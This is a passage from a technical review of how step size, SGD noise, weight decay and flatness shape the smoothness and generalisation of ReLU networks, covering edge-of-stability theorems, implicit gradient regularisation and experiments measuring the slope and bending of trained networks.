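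The lower bound, n^(−2/(d+1)), shows that the weakness isn't just an artefact of this proof. A cap that holds about one of the n examples has a height h of about n^(−2/(d+1)). About h^(−(d−1)/2) such caps fit on the surface without overlapping, and together they hold a share of about h of all inputs. A network can put a neuron on each cap and choose its output there freely, up to a fixed size, while its weighted path norm stays small, and one noisy label per cap isn't enough to determine which choice is right.

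For low-norm solutions (the networks that minimise the loss with weight decay), the gap shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4), regardless of the number of input variables. The figures in brackets in the table are how many times more data it takes to halve each bound.

| Inputs d | Stable solutions, upper bound | Stable solutions, lower bound | Low-norm solutions, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/4) (16) | n^(−1) (2) | n^(−1/4) (16) |
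| 5 | n^(−1/12) (4,096) | n^(−1/3) (8) | n^(−1/4) (16) |
| 20 | n^(−1/42) (4 trillion) | n^(−2/21) (about 1,450) | n^(−1/4) (16) |

The upper and lower bounds are far apart. With five inputs, the lower bound still falls faster than n^(−1/4), so the bounds don't settle whether stable solutions do worse than low-norm ones. The rates prove a separation only from eight inputs on, where 2/(d + 1) is below 1/4. The separation then grows quickly, because the amount of data that stable solutions need rises exponentially with d.

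Including the edge weakens the guarantee even with one input. Qiao and colleagues' rate of n^(−4/5) for the squared distance from the true function holds only in the interior of the data. Over the whole interval the guaranteed rate slows to n^(−4/11), and no method can do better than n^(−1/2) for the class of functions that the stability condition describes.

These rates concern the worst stable solution. GD could in principle avoid the bad ones, so it matters what it does in practice.

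### What GD did with ten inputs

The main experiment trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 inputs from the ten-dimensional unit ball. The true function was linear with a slope of 1, and the labels had noise with variance 1. With a step size η of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2, as expected at the edge of stability, and the final error was 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, the error was 0.055.

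The main text calls both numbers "train MSE" and describes the first network as overfitted, which makes sense only if the error is the squared distance from the noise-free function at the training inputs. If the error were measured against the noisy labels, a value near 1 would mean that the network had not fitted the noise, and 0.055 would mean that it had memorised nearly all of it. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the first paper, uses the noise-free definition and calls the error the "true MSE". By this measure, a network that reproduces every noisy label scores about 1, so the large-step network had memorised the noise.

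The neurons behaved as the theory suggests. After large-step training, each fired on at most about 10% of the examples, but its weights remained large. With weight decay, all the neurons stayed active and the weights stayed small. The difference in step size can't explain this result through the stability condition, which allows far more bending at the weight-decay run's step of 0.01 than at the other run's step of 0.9.

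The size of the improvement is less informative about weight decay than it seems. A linear function with slope 1 has a variance of only 1/12 over this ball, so a network that always output zero would have an error of about 0.083. Ordinary linear regression would have an error of about 0.021. Weight decay did somewhat better than always outputting zero and worse than linear regression. The signal is so weak and the noise so large that almost any strong bias towards a simple function would help, but the large step did not provide one.

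A second experiment varied the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512 and the number of inputs from one to five. With η = 0.2 and no weight decay, the error fell more slowly with n when there were more inputs. With five inputs it shrank roughly like n^(−0.1), so 16 times as much data removes about a quarter of the error. With weight decay, the error shrank faster than n^(−0.5) throughout, so the same increase removes at least three quarters.

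Raising the step size did not solve the problem. In tests with five inputs and η times the number of passes held constant, larger steps left a larger share of neurons firing on only a few examples. GD also lowered the loss further by increasing the weights of the remaining active neurons.

Liang and colleagues offer an informal explanation of why GD gets stuck there. Once a neuron fires on only a few examples and the network fits them well, the neuron's gradient almost vanishes. Nothing then pulls its threshold back towards the centre of the data.

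### Data that are hard to shatter

Real images don't fill a high-dimensional ball evenly, so these rates may be too pessimistic for them. Liang and colleagues studied how the guarantee depends on the arrangement of the data, using *half-space depth*, an old statistical notion. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side. If a neuron's crease passes through a point of depth 0.2, the neuron is active on at least 20% of the data and inactive on at least 20%, so g can't be tiny. Points near the edge have a depth close to zero. Liang and colleagues use *data shatterability* to mean how easily neurons can cut the data into many small, separate regions.

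They first varied how close the data lie to the surface of the ball. In their family of distributions, the outer shell of thickness ε holds a fraction ε^α of the data. For five inputs, the lower bound on the error is n^(−1/21) when α = 0.1, so halving it takes about two million times as much data. When α = 5, most data lie near the centre and the lower bound is n^(−5/7), so halving it takes 2.6 times as much data. The upper bound also improves, from about n^(−0.01) to n^(−0.14). In experiments with five inputs, the error also fell faster with n when the data were more central.

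The extreme case is data on the surface of a sphere, where every example has an edge position. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most one neuron per example can fit any labels exactly with a sharpness of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

where D bounds the size of the labels. The construction gives each example a neuron that fires on it alone. With 512 examples and labels no larger than 1, the sharpness is at most 1.006, so GD can stay at this network for any step size up to 1.98, almost the limit of 2 for any exact fit. The labels can be pure noise and the step size still does nothing to rule the network out. Weight decay does, because the ordinary path norm of such a network is at least half the sum of the labels' sizes, or 256 if every label is 1 or −1.

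This is possible because the hidden neurons have biases. Without them, every crease passes through the origin, and each neuron fires on about half of inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. The gap then shrinks at about n^(−1/4) again.

Low-dimensional structure in the data also helps. Suppose the data lie on several flat pieces of dimension m in a d-dimensional space, spread evenly over a unit ball in each piece. Liang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), with an exponent that doesn't depend on d. On each piece, only the part of a neuron's weight vector along that piece has an effect. For data on lines, each neuron puts at most one kink on each line, as with a single input, and can't pick out an arbitrary example in the middle.

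The exponent is encouraging, but the bound is far too loose to predict an actual error because it contains a factor of J^(4/m), where J is the number of pieces. For 20 lines that factor is 160,000, and cancelling it at a rate of n^(−1/6) takes about 10³¹ examples.

The experiments are better evidence. With data on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, GD with noisy labels ended with an error against the true function of 0.07 for data on 20 lines and 1.02 for data on a sphere, which is about the variance of the noise. Most neurons fired on less than 10% of the data on the sphere, while many fired on 10% to 40% of the data on the lines.

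Liang and colleagues also compared 30,000 MNIST digits with random Gaussian inputs, using the same true function for both. GD quickly memorised the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on the digits it began to overfit only after tens of thousands of steps, and then mildly. The digits with low depth had the largest errors. The experiment used one data set and a made-up labelling rule, and it showed only a delay in memorising, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee for perfectly flat pieces.

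### Classification with the logistic loss

All of these results assume squared error, but classifiers usually train with the logistic or cross-entropy loss. For labels of 1 and −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Its second derivative with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to one of the classes. This is 0.25 when the output is 0, about 0.00005 when it is 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when it is 20. For squared error, the second derivative is constant. A classifier can therefore reach a flat region of the loss by becoming very confident, even if its function bends sharply.

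Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, turn this into a counterexample with one input, the case in which flatness had worked best. They take n equally spaced points with any labels at all, and a network whose output has size γ and the correct sign at every point. For a suitable choice of weights, the sharpness is at most of order

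(n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ)

Leaving out the constant factor, this is about 4.5 for 100 points and γ = 10, and about 0.0004 for γ = 20. With squared error, fitting noisy labels exactly makes the sharpness increase with n. Here the network fits every label with near certainty, and the solution gets flatter as the network's confidence grows, so no step size rules out such a fit.

Qiao and Wang also prove that solutions with bounded weights can't overfit in this way. In regions where the network remains uncertain, they show that flatness does limit how much the function bends, but the limit weakens as the predictions become more confident. Between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain regions, stable solutions reach a nearly optimal error rate, provided that GD has already found a solution whose excess error shrinks with n. Qiao and Wang don't prove that GD meets this condition, though larger steps gave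 simpler and smoother functions in their simulations.

Weight decay is the obvious way to keep the weights bounded. If bounding them keeps the predictions uncertain, the step size continues to limit how much the function can bend. For classifiers, weight decay and the step size may therefore work together, and treating one as a substitute for the other would be a mistake.

### Which examples the edge of stability favours

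Even when GD does train at the edge of stability, the effect differs between examples. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (June 2026) tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using a network with two hidden layers and full-batch GD. The researchers followed four groups of 50 images:

- typical images with correct labels;
- images near the boundary between the classes;
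- distorted images with correct labels, pushed far away from the opposite class;
- typical images with the wrong label.

When the sharpness first reached 2/η, the researchers copied the network. They kept training one copy with the same step size, and it stayed at the edge of stability. They halved the step size for the other, which doubled the threshold, so that copy left the edge until its sharpness reached the new threshold. With squared error, the copy at the edge learned the distorted and mislabelled images faster than the other copy, and the typical and boundary images more slowly. The researchers repeated the comparison from five random starts. Each pair of copies had the same history, so the change of step size must have caused the difference.

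A group gained when its combined gradient pointed along the direction of highest curvature and didn't fade. To test the first condition, the researchers pushed the distorted images equally far but in random directions. The group's influence on the direction of highest curvature fell about tenfold, and its advantage largely disappeared. To test the second, they switched to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The gradients of the distorted images faded as the network became confident about those images, and only the mislabelled images gained. In this experiment, staying at the edge of stability with cross-entropy sped up the learning of wrong labels, which is not what one expects from a regulariser.

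The pattern weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images with five or ten classes, every group did better away from the edge. In some tests, the edge seemed to improve resistance to adversarial changes when boundary images dominate the sharpest direction, but these tests used a single random start.

A small two-dimensional experiment in the same paper connects this with neural shattering. Eight of the 208 points were displaced from the rest in the same direction. Two of the network's 50 neurons fired on 88% and 75% of the displaced points and on at most 1.5% of the others, and had about twice the typical weight. One was already selective at the start of training and the other became so shortly before the sharpness reached 2/η, so the edge of stability didn't create these neurons. They also responded to a whole group of points, whereas in severe shattering individual examples have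 their own neurons.

### Can the step size replace weight decay?

The idea that SGD makes weight decay redundant assumes that the step size already keeps the function simple. For networks with one hidden layer, the theorems support this only where neurons can't easily isolate examples, as in the middle of one-dimensional data or when the data lie on a few low-dimensional pieces. When noisy data fill a high-dimensional ball or lie on a sphere, a stable network can memorise them. Weight decay would discourage this because it penalises the size of a neuron's weights however few examples the neuron fires on.

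Weight decay also changes the edge of stability. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected ReLU networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full-batch GD with a step size η of 0.02. A simple calculation predicts that weight decay of strength γ lowers the ceiling on the sharpness of the data loss from 2/η to 2/η − γ. For γ = 0.02, that is a drop from 100 to 99.98, but the sharpness settled near 80. If the same drop happened in a one-hidden-layer network that fits its data exactly, the limit on the weighted path norm would fall from 49.5 to 39.5.

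Saether and colleagues attribute the drop to the steady shrinking of all the weights. When sharpness tends to rise with the overall size of the weights, shrinking them lowers it, and above a critical γ this effect outweighs the tendency of sharpness to grow during training. The effect was too weak for that in convolutional networks, where weight decay slowed the growth of sharpness and damped its oscillations, but sharpness still settled near 2/η. The effect of weight decay beyond that of the step size therefore depends on the architecture.

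Nearly all of this evidence comes from full-batch GD, and the noise from small batches can rule out further solutions. The shattering results therefore refute the claim that a large step size alone replaces weight decay, but they don't settle whether the noise provides some of the regularisation that is missing.

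## Arguments that step size and noise hold down the function's slope

The argument that step size and noise limit the slope of deeper networks has two parts. First, training is supposed to keep the output from responding too strongly to changes in the weights. Second, a network whose output responds weakly to changes in its weights is supposed to respond weakly to changes in its input too.

### The first layer links weights to inputs

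Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the fact that almost every network begins by multiplying its input x by a weight matrix W₁. The output f then depends on x only through u = W₁x. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to u. By the chain rule,

∇f with respect to W₁ = g·xᵀ, which has length ‖g‖·‖x‖

∇f with respect to x = W₁ᵀg, which has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖

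where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ stretches any input. Both gradients contain g, so

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

With half the average squared error as the loss, the trace of the Hessian H (the sum of its eigenvalues) at an exact fit equals the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples, where ∇f now covers all the weights. This gives

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr(H)

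The left side is the slope penalty that Hoffman and colleagues explicitly added to the loss. Ma and Ying call the trace "flatness", although a larger value means a sharper minimum.

The neuron max(0, x − 1) has a = 1, w = 1 and b = −1. With the single training example (2, 1), its derivatives with respect to a, w and b are 1, 2 and 1, so the trace is the sum of their squares, 6. The bound on the squared slope is (1/4) × 6 = 1.5, and the actual squared slope is 1.

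The step size η affects the bound through the stability condition. At a stable minimum, the squared derivative of the output with respect to any one weight, averaged over the examples, is at most 2/η. Summing over all p weights gives tr(H) ≤ 2p/η. For a network with 900,000 weights and a step size of 0.1, this limit is 18 million, which is too large to be a useful estimate of the slope, though the theorem does suggest how the slope might depend on the step size.

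### What the noise of SGD adds

Noise makes SGD unstable at some minima where full-batch GD could stay. Suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, and SGD uses one example per step with η = 1. The sharpness is 1, below the threshold of 2, both when the output's derivative with respect to the weight is 1 on every example and when it is 10 on one example and 0 on the other 99. In the first case, a single SGD step removes any displacement from the minimum. In the second, a step has a 99% chance of leaving the displacement unchanged and a 1% chance of multiplying it by −99. The average displacement after a step is zero, as it is for GD, but the average squared displacement grows 99-fold.

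Ma and Ying capture this with *kth-order linear stability*. For k = 2 it requires that the average squared displacement stay bounded when SGD starts near the minimum, and for larger k it makes the same demand of higher powers. They prove that at such a minimum the derivatives aᵢⱼ of the output on example i with respect to weight j satisfy

(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ 2ᵏ·B^(k−1)/ηᵏ

where B is the batch size. For k = 1 the batch size drops out. For k = 2 the limit is 4B/η², which is 4 in the example. The left side is 1 when all the derivatives are 1, and 100 when a single example has all the influence.

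Combined with the first-layer inequality, this limits higher averages of the slope, which give more weight to the steepest places. The limit for k = 2 is proportional to B^(1/4), so dividing the batch size by 16 halves it. The number of weights also has less effect for k = 2, where a million weights contribute a factor of about 32, compared with 1,000 for k = 1.

Ma and Ying also extend the limit on the slope to inputs near the training examples. A small shift in x changes W₁x in the same way as a suitable small change in W₁, so the slope nearby stays bounded if the derivatives with respect to the weights don't change abruptly. The resulting bound on the test error shrinks to zero with more data if the data occupy fewer than k dimensions, where k is the order of stability. Data with 20 dimensions would therefore need stability of order above 20, which the theorem assumes and doesn't derive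 from SGD.

They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 5,000 FashionMNIST images from five classes, and a VGG-style convolutional network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Each run lasted 100,000 SGD steps. They varied the step size with the batch size fixed at 20, then the batch size with the step size fixed at 0.1, and repeated each setting five times. For every trained network, they plotted the average size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights against the average size of its gradient with respect to the input. The two sizes were strongly correlated, and both were smaller after training with large step sizes or small batches. A residual network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes gave similar plots.

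The experimenters set the step size and batch size themselves, so the plots are fair evidence that these settings affect the slope at the training images. The plots are weaker evidence that the settings do so through the stability of the minimum, because the two gradients share the factor g and anything that shrinks g will shrink both.

### Finite steps follow a different loss

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, reach a related conclusion without looking at minima at all. They compare GD with *gradient flow*, the continuous path that GD would follow if its steps were infinitely small. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

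−η∇L + (η²/2)·H∇L + …

because the gradient changes along the way. A GD step moves them by −η∇L only. To find a flow that passes through the points GD actually visits, one can add −(η/2)·H∇L to the direction of movement, which cancels the η² term. This correction equals −∇(η/4)‖∇L‖², so GD approximately follows the gradient flow of a modified loss:

L(θ) + (η/4)·‖∇L(θ)‖²

The added term is the *implicit gradient regulariser*. For L = ½sθ² with s = 10 and η = 0.01, a GD step multiplies θ by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies θ by 0.9048 on L and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

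The term is a regulariser only relative to gradient flow, since each GD step is exactly −η∇L. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the term as a known answer to test its method of measuring implicit regularisation. It compares GD with an accurate numerical solution of the flow, because a comparison with −η∇L would show no difference.

The added term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. The term can only change which of them GD reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the model f(x) = a·b·x and one training example (x, y). Here the added term is (η/2)·(a² + b²)·x²·L, and larger steps led to minima with a smaller a² + b². But every minimum has ab = y/x, so in this model the implicit regulariser changes the weights GD finds without changing the function they compute.

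Step size could also change the function in real networks. Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. At the point of best test accuracy, the networks trained with larger steps had smaller loss gradients and higher accuracy. Explicitly adding a multiple of ‖∇L‖² to the loss also raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%.

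Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to SGD. Averaged over all the orders in which SGD could visit the m batches of an epoch (one pass through the data), the modified loss is

L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. If two batches have gradients 3 and −1 for a single weight, the full gradient is 1, so GD has a penalty of (η/4) × 1 and SGD one of (η/4) × 5. The extra 4 is the variance between the batches. With random batches, its size is roughly proportional to η/B.

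To test this, Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32 and a very small step size of 2⁻⁹, and added the regulariser to the loss explicitly, with strength λ. Test accuracy rose, and the best λ was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best step size for ordinary SGD. The added term therefore recovered much of the benefit of large steps.

In another test, they took n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. This keeps the noise the same to a first approximation but divides the regulariser by n. Best accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16. They conclude that, at least for this network and data set, SGD's advantage comes from the size of its steps, not from noise acting like a temperature.

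The derivation requires the step size η times the number of batches per epoch to be small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". With 50,000 images, a batch size of 32 and their best step size, the product is about 24. The form of the SGD term also depends on how the calculation is set up. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a version that replaces the pressure on individual batch gradients with a pressure for gradients late in the epoch to point the same way as those early in it.

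The argument also does not describe the edge of stability. Close to the 2/η threshold, GD overshoots the minimum at each step, which gradient flow on a smooth one-dimensional loss never does. The modified loss therefore describes training well below the threshold, but the limits on bending come from the threshold itself.

### Geometric complexity

The implicit regulariser acts on gradients with respect to the weights. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, argue that it also holds down the slope of the function. They first trained a ReLU network with three layers of 300 units on ten points in one dimension, using SGD without explicit regularisation. A network of this size can produce thousands of linear pieces, but the function it learned was close to the shortest path through the points.

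The length of a graph is ∫√(1 + f′(x)²) dx. For gentle slopes, this is approximately the length of the interval plus ½∫f′(x)² dx, which is called the *Dirichlet energy*. The approximation is very accurate at a slope of 0.1, but at a slope of 3 it gives a length of 5.5 per unit of x, when the true length is 3.16. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) defines the *geometric complexity* of a network as the average squared size of its Jacobian at the training inputs. For classifiers, the paper uses the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

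Their argument continues from the SGD term above. With squared error and one example per batch, the penalty for example i is

(η/4)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²·‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to all the weights. A generalisation of Ma and Ying's inequality then covers every layer:

‖∇ₓf(x)‖² · Σₗ (1 + ‖hₗ(x)‖²)/(‖Wₗ‖²·‖hₗ′(x)‖²) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²

where hₗ(x) is the signal entering layer l and hₗ′ its derivative with respect to the input. If the sum on the left doesn't shrink too fast, pushing down the right side pushes down the slope.

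This argument has several weaknesses. The squared error multiplies the penalty, so the penalty fades as the network fits its data, as the double backpropagation penalty does. The pressure is strongest early in training, when the weight matrices are small and the sum is large, and it weakens as the matrices grow and the sum shrinks. With larger batches, the modified loss also contains products of different examples' gradients, which must be small or positive for the pressure to work as described. Like a slope penalty at the training inputs, the complexity does not capture jumps between those inputs.

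The ten-point demonstration doesn't separate the effect of the step size from that of the starting weights. Standard starting weights give a function close to zero, with almost no slope, which becomes more complicated only as the network fits the points. The 2022 paper reports that deeper networks start even closer to zero. Jin and Montúfar's theorem shows that very wide networks learn smooth curves even with tiny steps, for which the implicit regulariser is negligible.

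Dherin, Munn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different step sizes and batch sizes, all to zero training loss. Larger steps and smaller batches led to lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, with similar results for momentum and Adam. But weight decay, label noise and penalties on each layer's largest stretch also lowered the complexity, so a low value alone doesn't show what caused it. Adding the complexity to the loss as an explicit penalty raised accuracy further, so SGD alone was not providing the full benefit of lower complexity. Volhejn and Lampert's search for smoother networks that fit equally well also counts against the idea that SGD minimises slope.

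### Sharpness depends on the weights, not only on the function

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised the best-known objection to explanations based on flatness. They prove that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network, which leaves the function unchanged, can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp. Another common definition measures flatness by the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays low, but this volume is infinite at every minimum they consider, so it cannot distinguish between them. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling individual neurons can still change the measures proposed in response.

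The rescaling objection shows that a sharp minimum can compute a good function. But rescaling can't reduce sharpness below a lower bound that depends on the function, so the objection doesn't show that a flat minimum can compute a bad one. Ma and Ying accept the objection and claim only that flatness may be sufficient for good generalisation. However, their bound on the slope also contains ‖W₁‖², which flatness doesn't control.

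A second neuron for the training example (2, 1) has a = 1, w = 10 and b = −19. It computes 10·max(0, x − 1.9), which equals 1 at x = 2. Its derivatives with respect to a, w and b are again 1, 2 and 1, so the minimum is as sharp as that of max(0, x − 1), and GD can stay at either with the same step sizes. But its slope is 10 instead of 1. Weight decay favours the gentler neuron, whose penalty ½(a² + w²) is 1, compared with 50.5 for the steeper one.

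Ma and Ying reply that SGD doesn't reach such lopsided solutions in practice. For a ReLU neuron, very small gradient steps change a² by the same amount as w² + b², so the two stay nearly equal if the neuron starts with tiny weights. When rescaled to meet this condition, the gentle neuron has a sharpness of about 7.8 and the steep one about 107. GD can then stay at the gentle neuron for step sizes up to 0.26, but at the steep one only up to 0.019. So the step size limits the slope in this example, but only when the starting weights keep the layers balanced.

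Large steps and noise can disturb the balance, so Ma and Ying also measured ‖W₁‖ during training. In their FashionMNIST network, it grew from 1.03 at the start to 2.26 after 20,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000. The factor ‖W₁‖² in the bound therefore grew nearly fivefold and then levelled off.

Flatness isn't always sufficient for good generalisation either. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and identifies three kinds of setting. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms designed to find flat minima fail to generalise. In the third, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the algorithms still generalise well, so flatness alone can't explain their success.

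### Does SGD's noise favour flat minima?

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, dispute the first part of the argument. They apply Smith and colleagues' modified loss to deep networks without activation functions, trained on labels with noise that the networks can't fit. SGD with small steps then tends towards the minima where the gradients vary least between batches, and these are the flattest minima only if the noise is equally strong in every output.

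Suppose a network with two layers and two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 has to learn to copy its inputs to its two outputs. The trace of the Hessian is

2·(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

where the norms are now sums of squared weights. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 in the first output and σ in the second, the average squared gradient of a single example is

(1 + σ²)·‖W₁‖² + 2·(‖row 1 of W₂‖² + σ²·‖row 2 of W₂‖²)

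For σ = 10, weights in the quiet output's row add 1/100 as much to this quantity as weights in the noisy output's row, but just as much to the trace. SGD is therefore biased towards large weights in the quiet row. The trace at the minimum it is biased towards is 18.7, compared with 8 at the flattest minimum. For σ = 100, the trace at the minimum it is biased towards is 146. For σ = 1, that minimum is the flattest one.

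Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency for more unequal noise to give sharper solutions in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, on both regression and classification tasks. In linear networks, sharpness stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch GD partway through training, so the noise was driving the rise. But all the minima of their linear model compute the same function, so, as in the model f(x) = abx, sharpness can change several-fold while the slope stays fixed.

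Noise has the opposite effect when training has already reached the edge of stability. Full-batch GD keeps the sharpness near 2/η, but under SGD it settles lower, and lower still with smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers an explanation in terms of two quantities: x, the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and y, the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. At each step, approximately,

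x ← −(1 + ηy)·x − ηζ

y ← y + η·(α − ½βx²)

where ζ is the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, α the rate at which training raises the sharpness, and β the strength with which oscillations lower it. For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² has to be 2α/β. But noise keeps adding to x², so y has to be negative for the oscillations to shrink by the same amount. Balancing the two gives

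sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is now the variance of ζ. The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. If the sharpness settles at 96 instead of 100 with batches of 128, the formula predicts 84 with batches of 32, provided that α and β stay the same. With full-batch GD the gap disappears.

The measured gaps agreed with the formula in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The proof assumes that one direction is clearly sharper than the rest, and that the size of the noise and the number of steps are limited.

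These two results are compatible because they describe different conditions. Xu and colleagues' calculation keeps only the leading effect of a small step size, and they leave open whether large steps would suppress the drift towards sharper minima. The sharpness gap arises only once the sharpness reaches the level at which GD would start to oscillate. Whether noise flattens or sharpens the minimum therefore depends on the step size and on how the label noise is spread over the outputs. Relating either effect to the function's slope also requires the weight norms in Ma and Ying's bound.

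## Measurements of how smooth trained networks are

The theorems on stability and step size set upper limits on how steep or curved a trained network's function can be, but they don't determine how smooth real networks are or whether a smoother function would fit the same data. In 2020, Volhejn and Lampert tested what they call the smoothness conjecture, that SGD returns one of the smoothest networks that fit the data.

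They made 45 small tasks from MNIST, one for each pair of digits, with 10,000 images per task and targets of −1 for one digit and 1 for the other. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. It trained with batches of 64 and a step size of 0.01 until the average squared error fell below 10⁻⁵, so that all the networks fitted their data about equally well. Volhejn and Lampert then computed four measures, the first three on test images:

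- the *gradient norm*, which is the average slope S₁;
- the *function path length*, which adds up every rise and fall of the output along a straight line between two images, averaged over many pairs;
- the *gradient path length*, which does the same for the gradient;
- the *weights product*, which is the path norm Σ|aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖.

The gradient norm and the function path length measure slope, and the other two measure bending.

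### Does more data make the function rougher?

If training always returned the smoothest function that fits, adding examples could never make the function smoother, because any function that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. Volhejn and Lampert therefore trained on eight nested sets of images, doubling in size from 64 to 8,192, and checked whether the measures rose with the amount of data. They scored the order with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of sizes in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total of 28 pairs.

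Both bending measures scored 1.0 on every task. The gradient norm averaged 0.16, meaning about 16 of 28 pairs were in the expected order, and the function path length averaged 0.07, or about 15 pairs.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a procedure that always ended with twice the least possible bending would also score 1.0. The low score for function path length is also inconclusive. Between images of different digits the output has to move from −1 to 1, which adds at least 2, and between images of the same digit it needn't move. The average for a network that classifies well is therefore at least about 1. SGD's networks averaged 1.17, close enough to that minimum that small random differences between runs could easily change their order.

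### Searching for a smoother network

In the other, more direct test, Volhejn and Lampert added each measure in turn to the loss as a penalty of strength λ, and looked at the strongest penalty that still let training reach a loss of 10⁻⁵. The values are averages over the 45 tasks.

| Measure | SGD alone | With penalty | Strongest usable λ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.93 | 0.29 | 10⁻³ | 69% |
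| Function path length | 1.17 | 1.05 | 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| Gradient path length | 2.62 | 2.35 | 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
| Weights product | 12.84 | 11.57 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |

Volhejn and Lampert report that both slope measures fell by about 70% and both bending measures by about 10%. They conclude that SGD does not minimise slope but may well minimise bending.

The 70% reduction in function path length, however, counts only the part above the floor of 1. The bending measures had no such floor, so their reductions were calculated relative to 0, which a network that fits the data is unlikely to reach. A function with no bending is linear, and a linear function of 784 pixels generally can't match 10,000 targets almost exactly. If the lowest possible gradient path length were 2.23, the fall from 2.62 to 2.35 would also remove about 70% of the excess. In raw values, the gradient norm is the outlier among the four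 measures, and the experiment doesn't clearly separate slope from bending.

The result for the gradient norm is solid, but SGD could favour functions that bend little and still leave a large gradient norm. Penalising the gradient norm, like any slope penalty at the training inputs, can favour a function that is flat around each image and steep in between. The function that bends least between two points with different targets is a straight line, which isn't flat at either end.

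Volhejn and Lampert acknowledge that their search may also have missed straighter functions. Training reached the target loss only when the penalties on bending were weak. This could be because much straighter fits don't exist, or because SGD couldn't find them with a noisy penalty computed on small batches. Volhejn and Lampert also raised the step size to 0.1 for the two path-length penalties to speed up training. They saw no negative side effects, but a larger step size alone can change how much a function bends.

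The starting weights matter at least as much. Volhejn and Lampert made them ten times smaller than usual, because earlier work and their own trials had shown that smaller starting weights lead to smoother functions. This makes the weights product about 0.24 before training, whereas the usual starting weights would make it about 24, nearly twice its value in the trained networks. The product could therefore end low simply because it starts near zero and training adds only what is needed to fit the data. The experiment used small networks on easy tasks and no other optimiser, so it can't show whether SGD or the small starting weights kept the bending low.

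### An upper limit is not a minimum

Ma and Ying proved that the stability of SGD limits the slope, and their scatter plots show smaller slopes after training with larger steps. This is consistent with the finding that a penalty can cut the gradient norm by two thirds, because a limit on the slope doesn't imply that it is as small as possible.

Ma and Ying's limit on the trace of the Hessian, 2p/η for p weights and step size η, is also very loose for Volhejn and Lampert's networks. These have about 201,000 weights and biases and were trained with a step size equivalent to 0.02 on half the squared error, so the limit is about 20 million.

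The theorems on bending also give upper limits, and they restrict training only once the sharpness has risen to 2/η, as it did in Mulayoff and colleagues' step-size experiment. Volhejn and Lampert didn't measure sharpness, so the small bending of their networks may have had another cause.

### Slope over training time and network width

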